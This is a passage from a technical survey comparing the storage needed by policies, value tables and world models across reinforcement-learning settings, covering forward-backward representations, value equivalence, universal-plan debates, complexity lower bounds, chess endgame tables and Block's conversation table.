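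In *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021), the agent works with all possible policies at once instead of a limited list. The successor features of all policies form a convex set, and only its corners matter for finding optimal policies. For one state in a 3 × 3 grid with two features, the set had only five corners, each from a policy that is optimal there for some reward. In larger problems, the set can easily become too complicated to use. Brantley and colleagues calculate the set from an accurate transition model, so it adds to a planner's storage instead of replacing it.

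### Forward-backward representations

Successor features require someone to choose the features, but a forward-backward representation learns them, along with a way to calculate the right policy for each reward. Touati and colleagues describe a backward function B, which gives each state a vector of k numbers, and a forward function F, which gives each state-action pair another vector of k numbers that depends on the task. The dot product of the two vectors, weighted by how common the state given to B is in the training data, gives the discounted number of visits to that state.

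To handle a new reward, an agent with these functions multiplies each state's vector B by that state's reward and averages the results over the training data, which gives a task vector z. In each state, it then picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. If the task is to reach a particular state, z is that state's vector B. This procedure is optimal for every reward function if the two functions reproduce the visits exactly.

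The exact version, however, saves no space. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs k to be at least SA when rewards may depend on the action as well as the state. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) treats B as a matrix with k numbers for each state-action pair, and F as a matrix of the same size for each z. With 100 pairs and k = 100, B alone takes 80,000 bits, more than five times as many as the dense model.

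At k = SA there is also a trivial solution in which z is the list of rewards and F is the successor representation of the best policy for those rewards. B then contains no information about transitions, and F must store or calculate a successor representation for every reward function. A table for F would be larger than the list of policies it was supposed to replace.

In practice, k is much smaller than SA and a neural network calculates F, so the saving depends on how well the network exploits similarities between tasks. Touati and colleagues note that for a finite k in a continuous environment, the policies are exactly optimal only for a k-dimensional family of rewards. Zheng and colleagues show that when k is below SA, the error in the predicted optimal values can be arbitrarily large for some reward functions. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) gives an upper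 bound on the resulting loss, but the bound grows with the size of the rewards, so the two results are compatible.

Approximate versions still work fairly well. With good training data, Touati and colleagues' agent reached 85% of the performance of agents trained separately for each of 13 simulated control tasks. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) applies the approach to a humanoid body.

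Learning F is difficult because the visits depend on the policy and the policy depends on F. Zheng and colleagues avoid this circular dependence by learning the visits for one fixed policy and improving on that policy once for each reward. Their method performed 24% better on average than the original across ten sets of control problems. An exact table of visits for one policy is equivalent to a transition model, so it would contain the information needed to plan optimally for every reward. But the agent uses it to improve the policy only once, which doesn't guarantee an optimal policy.

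### Models that are right only where it matters

Simplifying the model can also save storage. Planning uses averages over the possible next states, so a model with the wrong probabilities is good enough if it gives the right averages. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) call two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions on states if one planning update with any of those policies and functions gives the same result under both models.

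For example, the robot needs 3, 2, 1 and 0 steps to reach room 4 from rooms 1, 2, 3 and 4. A push at the sticky door from room 1 takes it to room 4 with probability 1/4 and otherwise leaves it in room 1, so the average number of steps remaining after a push is 3/4 × 3 = 2.25. Suppose a false model has the push leading to room 2 with probability 3/4 and leaving the robot in room 1 otherwise. The average is again 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 3 = 2.25, so a planner using the false model still finds the right route to room 4 from every room. But if the robot must be in room 4 at the very next step, a push has no chance of success under the false model, while the true chance is 25%.

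The more policies and functions a model must be right for, the fewer models qualify. Grimm and colleagues prove that with m independent policies and v independent functions, the set of remaining models has at most S(SA − mv) dimensions, or free numbers. With 20 states and five actions, five policies can cover every action in every state, and the bound becomes 100 × (20 − v). It falls to 1,000 for ten functions and to zero for 20, leaving only the true model. Since probabilities add up to one, 19 functions can be enough, just as 19 Q-tables were in the earlier count. With fewer than five policies, some effects of the actions may stay undetermined no matter how many functions are used.

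The saving in bits follows from Carathéodory's theorem. To give the right averages for v functions, a model needs at most v + 1 possible next states for each state-action pair. For one function, two next states are enough, and the model takes 1,664 bits instead of 15,200, ignoring rounding. This format takes fewer bits than the dense one for up to 11 functions.

Q-tables for the same goals are even shorter, at 800 bits each. The model takes less storage than separate Q-tables when many goals depend on a few functions, because a model that is right for those functions is also right for all their weighted sums. If the value functions of a thousand goals are all weighted sums of five functions, a model of about 6,600 bits is enough for all of them, while separate Q-tables take 800,000 bits.

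Limited storage can also make the most accurate model the wrong one to store. Grimm and colleagues show that among the models an agent can represent, the one that best fits observed transitions may not be value equivalent, even if another one is. In their experiments, models trained for value equivalence outperformed conventional models of the same capacity.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) sets a weaker requirement. The model only has to give the right long-term value for each policy in a set, under one fixed reward function. Even when the set includes every policy, several models usually meet this condition, and planning with any of them gives an optimal policy. For instance, if the state includes a background picture that never affects the reward, the model can have the picture change in any way. Grimm and colleagues argue that MuZero, a program that plans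 with a learned model, is in effect trained for a similar property. An agent with a single reward may therefore never need a complete model, however well it must perform. It needs the missing parts only when other rewards depend on them.

### Partial models and affordances

A model can also omit whole state-action pairs. Khetarpal and colleagues define an affordance as a state-action pair that produces an intended result closely enough. Picking up a block is an affordance when the gripper is next to it, but not when it is across the room. A partial model covers only the affordances. If they make up 20 of the 100 state-action pairs in the usual example, a dense partial model takes 3,040 bits instead of 15,200.

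Their theorem that capable agents encode a partial model uses the same kind of bets as the original theorem, with n tries each, but lets the agent do badly on some of them. On each bet, its chance of success may fall short of the best possible by more than ζ with a probability of at most δ, independently of the other bets. For each affordance, the probability that an estimate is off by more than

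½ √((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))) + x

is at most ρ^(nx)/(1 − ρ), where ρ = 2√(δ(1 − δ)) and x is any positive margin. With fifty tries, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the estimates are within 0.12 of the true probabilities at least 95% of the time. The theorem doesn't apply to the other state-action pairs, so the agent may know nothing about them.

Partial models also make planning faster. If a task takes ten actions in the right order and the agent tries sequences at random, it needs about 10 trillion attempts with 20 actions to choose from, but about 10 million with five. However, the partial model may lack an action the task requires, in which case the agent never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore have the agent occasionally try actions outside the partial model and adjust how often it does so. For sequences of ten actions, this takes at most about 63 times as many attempts as the best fixed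 rate would.

The researchers tested partial models on a simulated robot arm that had to move blocks close together, with a language model predicting the result of each action. With three blocks, a planner that considered every action found no successful plan in the four simulations it was allowed. When the language model first proposed which actions were possible, the planner needed 2.75 simulations on average. It still made 43 calls to the language model, compared with 40 without the proposals, because proposing actions also takes calls. When the researchers supplied the correct list of possible actions, the planner made only 16 calls. The same language model made the predictions in every case and took up the same space, so the experiment measured only the computation used in planning.

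## Environments whose states combine many features

The sizes so far depend on S, the number of states. People usually describe a situation by listing its features, and S grows exponentially with the number of features. In Boutilier and colleagues' office robot example, a state has six features: the robot's location, the tidiness of the lab, whether there is mail, whether the robot has the mail, whether the user wants coffee, and whether the robot has coffee. Location and tidiness can each take five values and the other four features are yes or no, so there are 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states.

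With seven actions, a policy table for this robot takes about 1,100 bits and a dense transition model takes 1.1 megabytes. But a few lines can describe what the actions do, because each one changes only one or two features. For example, taking the action "get coffee" in the coffee room gives the robot coffee and changes nothing else. An environment whose state is a combination of features is called a factored environment. Each new yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states but adds only a few rules.

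### Ten, fifty and three hundred features

An environment with f yes-or-no features has 2^f states, and a policy table needs a row for each. Suppose a feature's next value depends only on the action and three of the current features, and the features change independently given the current state. For each feature and action, the model can store which three features matter and eight probabilities, one for each combination of their values. With A actions and b bits per probability, that takes fA(3 log₂ f + 8b) bits. The next table uses five actions and 8-bit numbers, as before.

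| Features | States | Policy table for one goal | Rules for all features | Dense transition model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,024 | 297 bytes | 462 bytes | 5.2 megabytes |
| 50 | 10¹⁵ | 327 terabytes | 2.5 kilobytes | 6 × 10³⁰ bytes |
| 300 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 6 × 10⁸⁹ bytes | 17 kilobytes | 2 × 10¹⁸¹ bytes |

With 11 or more features, the policy table for a single goal takes more space than the rules, so the break-even size is below one goal. With 50 features, the table would fill about 17 hard disks of 20 terabytes each, and with 300 it would need far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The table of bets from the world-model theorem is even larger because it has a row for every transition, which means about 6 × 10³⁰ rows with 50 features.

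The rules stay short only if each feature depends on few others, or depends on many in some simple way. A feature that depends on k others in an arbitrary way needs 2^k probabilities, so if every feature depends on all the others in this way, the rules are as unmanageable as the table. Many environments people care about are much simpler. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. One sentence is enough to describe this environment completely, but the explicit transition model has about 10 million probabilities.

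This comparison is biased against the table, however, because the model is compressed and the policy is not. If the environment is regular enough to be described by short rules, its best policy may have a short description too.

### Most plans have no small circuit

The classic argument that it won't have one comes from Ginsberg's 1989 article *Universal Planning*. Ginsberg was attacking the roboticist Marcel Schoppers's proposal to give robots a "universal plan", meaning a policy that assigns to every possible situation an action the robot can take immediately. Schoppers meant to store the plan as a decision tree, while other researchers preferred a circuit of logic gates connected to the robot's sensors. Ginsberg therefore counted gates, so the argument covers compressed tables as well as explicit ones.

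A robot with f yes-or-no sensors can receive 2^f combinations of readings. If it only has to decide whether to act, a plan gives a yes or no for each combination, so there are 2^(2^f) different plans.

The number of circuits with g gates is much easier to limit. A gate has two inputs and one output, so there are only 16 types of gate. Each of the 2g gate inputs, and the final output of the circuit, must come from one of the g gates or f sensors. There are therefore at most

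16^g × (g + f)^(2g + 1)

circuits with g gates. If there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans need more gates.

With ten sensors there are 2¹⁰²⁴ plans. The formula allows at most about 2¹⁰¹⁹ circuits with 62 gates, so they can produce fewer than 4% of the plans. With 50 sensors, the number of circuits doesn't reach the number of plans until the circuits have about 12 trillion gates, and with 300 sensors they need about 3 × 10⁸⁷. Ginsberg estimated that a typical plan for f sensors needs on the order of 2^f gates. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) corrected this to the order of w/log w for w states, which is 2^f/f here and still grows almost as fast.

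Approximating the actions in a universal plan doesn't avoid the exponential growth in circuit size. Ginsberg considered a robot that may move 1.5 inches where the plan prescribes 1.6, and pointed out that even deciding whether to move needs an exponential number of gates. Allowing mistakes doesn't help much either. If the circuit can be wrong in 10% of states, one circuit can stand in for many plans, but a similar counting argument shows that with 50 sensors most plans still need about 7 trillion gates.

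Ginsberg states that the count assumes every combination of sensor readings is possible and the readings contain enough information to choose the action. The count also treats every function from readings to actions as a plan someone might want, but almost all such functions have no pattern and would be useless to a robot.

### Useful plans are not random functions

Ginsberg recognized this gap but left it to Schoppers to show that useful plans are special. The article's examples are meant to make that look unlikely. In one, a robot must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", and its plan has to cover more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Nils Nilsson had found a small circuit for this task, but only by giving the robot sensors that detected how much of the word was finished and which block to move first, and Ginsberg thought those sensors solved most of the problem.

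Ginsberg also had to explain why the count doesn't also rule out planners, since a computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates. Ginsberg's answer was that the environment "behaves in predictable ways", so a program can work out what to do. Chapman (1989) replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that if predictability lets a planner be small, it may let a plan be small too. Chapman added that the same count would prove vision impossible, because an arbitrary function of a million pixels also needs an astronomically large circuit.

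Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead, which copies any stack of lettered blocks it can see. The demonstration used 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. A circuit of 152 gates makes the program's decisions. The circuit has no model of the blocks and works through a simulated visual system that can keep a few markers on points of the scene and move them.

Blockhead copies a stack with a short routine. It puts one marker on the bottom block of the stack, has the visual system find another block with the same letter, and puts a second marker on that block. It moves a third marker to the top of the pile above the matching block, moves the pile to the table one block at a time, and puts the matching block on the new stack. It then moves the first marker up one block and repeats the process. The routine doesn't depend on which other blocks are in the pile, so nearly all the differences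 between the 10⁵⁶ arrangements are irrelevant to it.

Blockhead is good evidence that a huge number of states doesn't require a huge policy. The goal is part of the scene, so the same circuit handles every stack it might be asked to copy, and its storage doesn't grow with the number of goals. But the 152 gates don't include the visual system, which does all the searching for blocks. In the actual program, the visual system read the blocks' positions directly from the simulator's data instead of working them out from an image. The routine also doesn't look for the fewest moves, so a goal that penalized unnecessary moves would need a more complicated policy.

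Schoppers replied with *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), which described universal plans as stored reactions to classes of situations that save time but use more space. That trade seemed worth making, within limits. The 1994 article added a calculation for a world of N blocks, where the number of states is about N^N but universal plans grow only as N³. Ignoring constants, 45 blocks give a plan size of about 91,000, compared with about 10⁷⁴ states. The plans are smaller because their rules use variables. A rule such as "if some block x is on the block you need, move x to the table" covers every choice of x, while a plain circuit needs separate gates for each block.

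*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguished plans that prescribe an action in every situation from plans that cover only some situations and mostly store the results of earlier planning. In the original article, Ginsberg had accepted preparing for likely situations, as long as the agent could plan again when something unlikely happened. The remaining dispute was over complete plans, and neither side had a general result about them, because the count was about random functions and the replies were about blocks.

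### Short rules without a short, quick policy

Counting can't show that optimal policies need long descriptions when the environments have short rules, because there are too few such environments. The rules for 50 features in the earlier table take about 20,000 bits, so they can describe at most about 2^20,000 environments. For any one goal, with a fixed way of breaking ties, each environment has one optimal policy, so there are no more optimal policies than environments. There are 5 to the power 2⁵⁰ possible policies, so practically none of them is optimal in any such environment. Those that are optimal have short descriptions, because a program can regenerate each one from the rules and a planner, as in the general bound on compressed tables.

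That program may take a very long time to run, though, whereas the number of gates in a circuit limits its computation because each gate operates only once. Liberatore proved, under an assumption that most complexity theorists accept, that some environments with short rules have no policy that is both short and quick to run.

The proof builds a well-known problem, 3-SAT, into the environment. The input to 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅", each with three terms, and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the n variables makes every clause true. The agent first repeats an action that adds random terms to the state until they form a list of clauses. It then has to declare the list satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Finally, the environment picks a random value for each variable.

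Declaring "unsatisfiable" always earns 2. Declaring "satisfiable" earns 2^(n+1) if the random values satisfy every clause and 1 if they don't. When no solution exists, declaring "satisfiable" therefore earns only 1. When at least one exists, the random values satisfy every clause with probability at least 1/2^n, so the expected reward is more than 2. For example, with three variables and one solution, it is 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 16 = 2.875. An optimal policy must therefore answer correctly for every possible list of clauses. The environment's rules are short because checking a proposed solution is easy, but a policy table for it contains the answers to all 3-SAT puzzles with n variables.

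NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in time polynomial in the size of the input, and 3-SAT is one of the hardest of them. P/poly is the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length, however hard that circuit is to find. Liberatore assumes that P/poly does not contain all of NP. If it did, an infinite sequence of complexity classes called the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Under this assumption, no polynomial bounds the size of optimal policies for environments of this kind. The theorem covers any data structure from which an agent can find the best action in polynomial time, even if the agent can use its whole history.

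Liberatore's result is about exactly optimal policies. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, by Allender, Arora and colleagues, gives a stronger result from the same period. Its environments are the same type as those in the earlier table, because each feature's next value depends on the action and on a fixed number of other features.

They start from a kind of interrogation called an Arthur–Merlin game. Arthur has limited time and a coin to toss. Merlin has unlimited computing power and wants to convince Arthur that the answer to some question is yes. Merlin has a strategy that always succeeds if the answer is yes, but every strategy almost certainly fails if it is no. Such games exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

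Allender and colleagues make Arthur the environment and Merlin the agent. The features are the bits of Arthur's memory, and each bit depends on only a few others because Arthur computes in small steps. The agent has two actions, sending a 0 or a 1, and gets a reward if it convinces Arthur. If a small circuit could earn even a thousandth of the best possible reward, anyone could run the game a thousand times with that circuit as Merlin and answer "yes" if Arthur was ever convinced. This answer would be wrong at most 37% of the time when the true answer is yes, and almost never when it is no. The whole procedure would be a small circuit for a PSPACE problem.

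Their assumption is therefore that P/poly does not contain all of PSPACE. This is weaker than Liberatore's assumption, since PSPACE includes NP, yet the conclusion is stronger. For any polynomials p and q, there are infinitely many environment sizes n at which no circuit of size p(n) or smaller earns more than 1/q(n) of the best possible reward. If we also assume that not every PSPACE problem has an Arthur–Merlin game with a constant number of questions, small circuits can't come within even an exponential factor of the best reward.

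Both theorems also limit agents with models. An agent that stores perfect rules in polynomial space and plans each action in polynomial time is equivalent to a polynomial-size circuit, so it must also fail in these environments. The planner's advantage over the table is that it can succeed if it has more than polynomial time to plan. These results don't support the idea that a small, fast and capable agent must be using a model, because no such agent exists in the hard cases.

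### The assumptions in 2026

Nobody has proved either assumption. Liberatore's would imply that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem (Fortnow and Gasarch, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026).

Two other results from late 2026 come close. One is the proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. In *VP ≠ VNP*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) write that the proof shows that computing the permanent of a matrix takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Logic circuits can also work on the bits of a number in other ways, and nobody knows whether they could solve the corresponding counting problems in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those problems, so the assumption of Allender and colleagues is still open as well.

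The other is OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Aaronson (2026) mentions in passing in *Podcast about the Topic*. Under this hypothesis, solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Without it, the policies in Liberatore's environments may grow more slowly than many researchers expected. The theorem still holds, because it requires only that the policies can outgrow every polynomial.

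For some problems, a lower bound on circuit size can be proved without unproven assumptions. Stockmeyer and Meyer, in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity*, proved that a circuit needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates to decide the truth of every formula of up to 610 symbols in a certain logical language. Even with gates the size of a proton, such a circuit would not fit in the known universe. The problem can be defined on one page, so an environment that rewarded the agent for correct answers would have a short description. But it would have to compute those answers itself, so unlike the environments in the two theorems, it could not run quickly.

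### Ranking models, policies and values

*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) compares how hard it is to represent the model, the policy and the value function of the same environment. It begins with a row of n switches. Each action flips two of them, and the agent earns a reward when all are off. Flipping two switches never changes whether the number of switches that are on is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward only if that number is even. Any circuit for the optimal value function must therefore determine whether that number is odd or even.

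For this task, circuits with a fixed number of layers need exponentially many gates to represent the optimal values, while a small circuit with a fixed number of layers can represent the rules. The proof needs no unproved assumption, but the result depends on the limit on layers. If gates can form a long chain, 49 of them are enough to find whether an odd number of 50 switches are on. The best policy is simple, since the agent only has to turn off any two switches that are on. The example shows that values can need more layers than models, but it is little evidence about total storage. Zhu and colleagues extend the example to a broader family of environments. In simulated robot-control tasks, they also found that approximations of the transition and reward functions had consistently lower errors than approximations of the optimal Q-function.

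*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* questions how significant the gap in the switch example is and constructs two families of environments with wider gaps. In the first, which is also based on 3-SAT, shallow circuits of polynomial size can represent the model, but finding the best action or its value is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP. In the second, shallow circuits can represent both the model and the policy, but computing the value amounts to evaluating an arbitrary logic circuit, which is one of the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time.

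The paper proves matching results for neural networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width. Such networks can represent the model in both families, the policy only in the second, and the optimal value in neither, given standard but unproved separations between complexity classes. The paper suggests that models are the easiest to represent, then policies, then values. That order holds in environments designed to show it, but it is easy to construct others in which the policy is the easiest to represent.

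### When the policy is simpler than the model

Suppose a robot sits in front of 50 lamps and five buttons. Each press changes the lamps according to a huge list with no pattern, which gives the next arrangement for every current arrangement and button. The robot earns a point whenever it presses the green button. Its best policy is to press the green button every time, which takes less than three bits to specify. An explicit policy table takes 327 terabytes because it repeats that choice for every arrangement. The transition model takes 35 petabytes and can't be compressed.

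Liberatore notes that a policy of always taking the same action has an exponentially long explicit table but a tiny circuit. Such policies are nearly optimal in many of the benchmark problems of Kinská and colleagues.

Schoppers's original example lies between the lamps and 3-SAT. A robot is stacking blocks while a baby wanders around and knocks them over. A transition model would have to predict what the baby does. A policy can instead look at the blocks and put back whichever has moved, which works if the baby eventually loses interest. Ginsberg replied that a sensible person would do something cleverer, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom, and that the best choice might depend on whose baby it was. How much of the model the policy needs therefore depends on how well it has to perform.

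The simple policy's advantage over the model also depends on the goal family, and lasts only while the goals ignore most of what the model describes. The green-button rule is useless if the robot is asked to turn on lamps 3 and 17. If the family includes the bets from the world-model theorem for every transition, no agent can succeed at every bet without storing the whole patternless list in some form.

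### Storage and planning time

A planner that stores 2.5 kilobytes of rules for 50 features may need far more memory while it runs. Value iteration, the method used for the robot in four rooms, keeps an estimate for every state. At 8 bits each, these estimates take up 1.1 petabytes of working memory, more than three times the size of the policy table that the planner replaces.

A planner can avoid this by trying one sequence of actions at a time and remembering only the current sequence and the best result so far. If each action has only one possible outcome in each state, looking 20 steps ahead requires about 1,000 bits to store the states along the way. This memory grows in proportion to the number of steps, but search time grows exponentially. With five actions available at each step, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences of 20 steps. At a billion sequences per second, searching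 them all takes 26 hours, and searching 30 steps ahead takes about 30,000 years.

Liberatore points out an apparent contradiction. Deciding whether some policy earns a certain reward takes polynomial time when the environment is given as an explicit list of states, but it is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE when the environment is given as short rules. Although the planning problem is the same in both cases, the explicit list is so long that time exponential in the number of features is only polynomial in the length of the list.

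### Chess endgame tables

Chess endgame tables are a real example of this growth. An endgame table records the outcome of every position with at most a certain number of pieces, assuming best play by both sides. Most chess programs use the Syzygy tables, by the programmer Ronald de Man, which since 2018 have covered all positions with up to seven pieces, except those where castling is still possible. The approximate sizes are as follows.

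| Pieces, including kings | Positions | Storage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| up to 5 | 26 billion | 1 gigabyte |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 150 gigabytes |
| 7 | 420 trillion | 18 terabytes |

The rules of chess are the same for three pieces as for 32, and a program that generates legal moves fits in a few kilobytes. The seven-piece tables therefore take up more than a billion times as much storage as the rules that determine their contents.

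These tables are already heavily compressed, to about 0.3 bits per position. A bare record of win, draw or loss would need 1.58 bits if the three were equally common and followed no pattern, so the outcomes are far from random. Ginsberg's article might suggest otherwise, because it uses chess as an example of a task without a small universal plan, on the grounds that moving one piece by a square often changes the best move. But the bits per position hardly change from five pieces to seven, so compression has divided the size by a roughly constant factor without slowing the growth, and each extra piece still multiplies the storage by more than 100. At the same rate per position, a table for the whole game, with about 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions, would take around 2 × 10⁴³ bytes. A better format might need much less, because these figures come from one compression method and aren't a lower limit.

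Using the tables also requires the rules of the game. The tables store outcomes and a measure of progress towards a win, not moves. To choose a move, a program generates each legal move, looks up the position it leads to and picks the move with the best result. In the terms used earlier, the program combines a value table with a deterministic model and looks one step ahead.

A short program can regenerate the tables from the rules by starting with every checkmate and working backwards, but for seven pieces this took months on powerful computers. Searching forwards during a game can't replace the tables in the hardest positions, because some seven-piece wins take more than 500 moves against the best defence. Other endgames need neither a table nor much search. For example, beginners learn a short procedure that always wins with a king and rook against a lone king, though not always in the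 fewest moves.

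## Success across many environments

So far the agent has faced a single environment whose rules never change. A company that sells the same cleaning robot to a thousand customers needs it to work in a thousand buildings. How much the robot must store depends on whether anyone tells it which building it is in.

### An agent that knows where it is

Suppose there are E possible environments, with K goals in each, and the agent's input identifies the environment. Storing every policy explicitly takes EK tables, or EKS log₂ A bits. A planner with a separate transition model for each environment stores E models. Both totals are proportional to E, so if the environments have nothing in common, the break-even number of goals per environment is the same as for a single environment.

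If the environments are related, one model can describe them all. Adding j independent switches to the deterministic example with 20 states and five actions gives E = 2^j environments. Each switch redirects one action in one state, for instance by locking a door. The shared model stores the 432 bits that describe the building with every switch off. Each switch adds about 11 bits, of which 6.6 identify the state-action pair it affects and 4.3 identify the state to which that action leads when the switch is on. The table below assumes one goal for each state.

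| Switches | Environments | Policy tables | Separate models | One shared model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 116 bytes | 54 bytes | 54 bytes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 119 kilobytes | 55 kilobytes | 68 bytes |
| 20 | 1 million | 122 megabytes | 57 megabytes | 81 bytes |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 128 terabytes | 59 terabytes | 109 bytes |

The switches act like features of the state that the agent can't change, so this is another factored environment, and the explicit table may again be far longer than necessary. If the best action for each goal and state depends on only three of the 40 switches, each entry can list those three switches and an action for each of their eight combined settings. The table for all 20 goals then takes 1.7 kilobytes. A table in this form grows exponentially only if many switches affect the same decision, as they may when the agent needs the shortest route through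 a building full of doors.

### One goal and many shifts

An agent that succeeds in enough related environments must encode what they have in common, even if it has only one goal. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved this for agents that make a single decision, such as a diagnosis. The paper describes the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which lists variables, the direct influences on each one, and the probabilities of its values given those influences. A shift changes the environment by applying a rule to a variable, such as fixing or reversing its value. Shifts can also be mixed, so that one happens with some probability and another otherwise.

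If the agent knows which shift has occurred and decides optimally under every mixture of shifts, then for almost all tasks an observer can work out the entire network of variables that influence its reward. The exceptions are finely tuned tasks, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the reward but never its average.

The observer finds the probabilities by looking for mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a robot earns a point for correctly predicting whether a door will stick, and the door sticks on 20% of dry days and 40% of damp ones. The observer asks what the robot would predict if every day were dry and somebody also jammed the door on a fraction q of days. The robot should switch from "won't stick" to "will stick" when q + 0.2(1 − q) reaches one half, which happens at q = 0.375. If every day were damp, it should switch at q = 0.167. The observer can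 calculate the 20% and the 40% from these two values, and so can tell that damp weather affects the door. The fraction q plays the same role as the number of successes in the bets on the robot's sticky door.

If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the observer may miss weak influences. Conversely, an approximate network is enough to make nearly optimal decisions under every shift, including for any other reward that depends on the same variables. An agent that handles all shifts for one goal therefore already has the information it needs for those other goals. Richens and colleagues' theorem for a fixed environment instead requires a large family of goals.

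An explicit table for this agent would be enormous. Each yes-or-no variable can be left alone, fixed at yes, fixed at no or reversed, so 20 variables allow 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations, not counting mixtures. The network takes only about 190 bytes to store if each variable depends on three others.

The theorem requires the agent to cope with shifts in every variable, including those it can't observe. It also excludes agents whose decisions affect the environment, and therefore any robot that moves things around. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes the second restriction. Richens and Everitt point out that their theorem also covers agents that succeed without being told the shift, since such an agent could receive this information and ignore it.

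### An agent that has to find out

An agent that isn't told which building it is in must choose its actions from its history alone. The right action in a given room may differ between buildings, so a table indexed only by room will fail in some of them. The crudest remedy is to store a row for every possible history.

After t steps, a history consists of t + 1 states and t actions, so there are S(SA)^t possible histories. Adding up all lengths from 0 to T gives

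S × ((SA)^(T+1) − 1) / (SA − 1)

rows, which is of the order of S(SA)^T because the longest histories far outnumber the rest. With 20 states and five actions, each extra step multiplies the table by 100. For a single goal it takes 5.9 megabytes for three steps, 59 gigabytes for five, and 590 million terabytes for ten.

The agent would never use most of these rows. If it doesn't act at random, its past actions follow from its own table, so it needs only one row for each sequence of states. That cuts the table for ten steps to 63 terabytes. If the environments are also deterministic, each combination of environment and starting state leads to one history, so the agent uses at most ES rows at each step instead of a number that grows exponentially. For the 1,024 environments with ten switches, the table for ten steps then takes 65 kilobytes.

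Even among the histories that can occur, most differences don't matter. Once the agent has identified its environment, it needs only log₂ E bits to remember which one it is, or 40 bits for 40 switches. It can then use its tables or shared model as if it had been given that information at the start. While it is still exploring, it must also remember which switches it hasn't tested. Each switch then has three possible entries instead of two, which raises the total to 64 bits.

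In an environment with chance events, the agent may never be certain which environment it is in, but it can still summarize what it has seen. If the only unknown is how often the sticky door opens, the order of successes and failures doesn't matter, so the agent only needs to count pushes and successes. Fifty pushes have 2⁵⁰ possible sequences of outcomes, but the two counts fit in 11 bits. More generally, the agent can keep a probability for each environment and update it after every step. The agent in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) does this for states and environments together, and treats the environments as modifications of one causal model. For a fixed number of steps, the best achievable value is the maximum of a finite set of linear functions of these probabilities, so planning methods for hidden states still apply.

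Even an agent that needs little memory may need a very large policy table. To explore in the best possible order, it needs a stored action for every combination of state and knowledge. With 40 switches that are each on, off or untested, there are 20 × 3⁴⁰ combinations, and a table for one goal takes 71 million terabytes. A planner could instead work out each action from the 109-byte model and 64 bits of memory, though finding the best order of exploration might take an extremely long time.

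### Block's conversation table

The classic example of a table indexed by histories is a thought experiment by the philosopher Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly. The machine finds the entries that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. It would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. In Block's view it still has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

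Block considers the objection that nobody could build such a table. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour of conversation holds 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. Block also describes a tree that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say. The tree branches only at the judge's 50 sentences, so it has about 10⁷⁵⁰ paths. This is the same saving as for the agent that doesn't have to list its own actions, and the table is still impossible to build.

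Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking the claim that intelligence simply means the capacity to respond sensibly. He also suggests that various tricks might let a smaller machine imitate an ordinary, easily distracted person, but accepts that they would only postpone the combinatorial explosion. McDermott (2013) argues in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that the example has to be an exhaustive table and can't rest on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks".

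One could instead rule the table out by definition, and count a system as intelligent only if it responds sensibly without an exponential explosion. Block answers that this gives up the original claim, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the machine. The same is true of Altair's limit on policy length, which excludes giant tables using a criterion other than behaviour.

### What memory must distinguish

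An agent can remember which of E environments it is in with log₂ E bits, but it may need fewer. If the same actions work in two buildings, the agent doesn't need to know which of them it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, by Khurram Yamin and colleagues, gives conditions under which the agent must tell environments apart.

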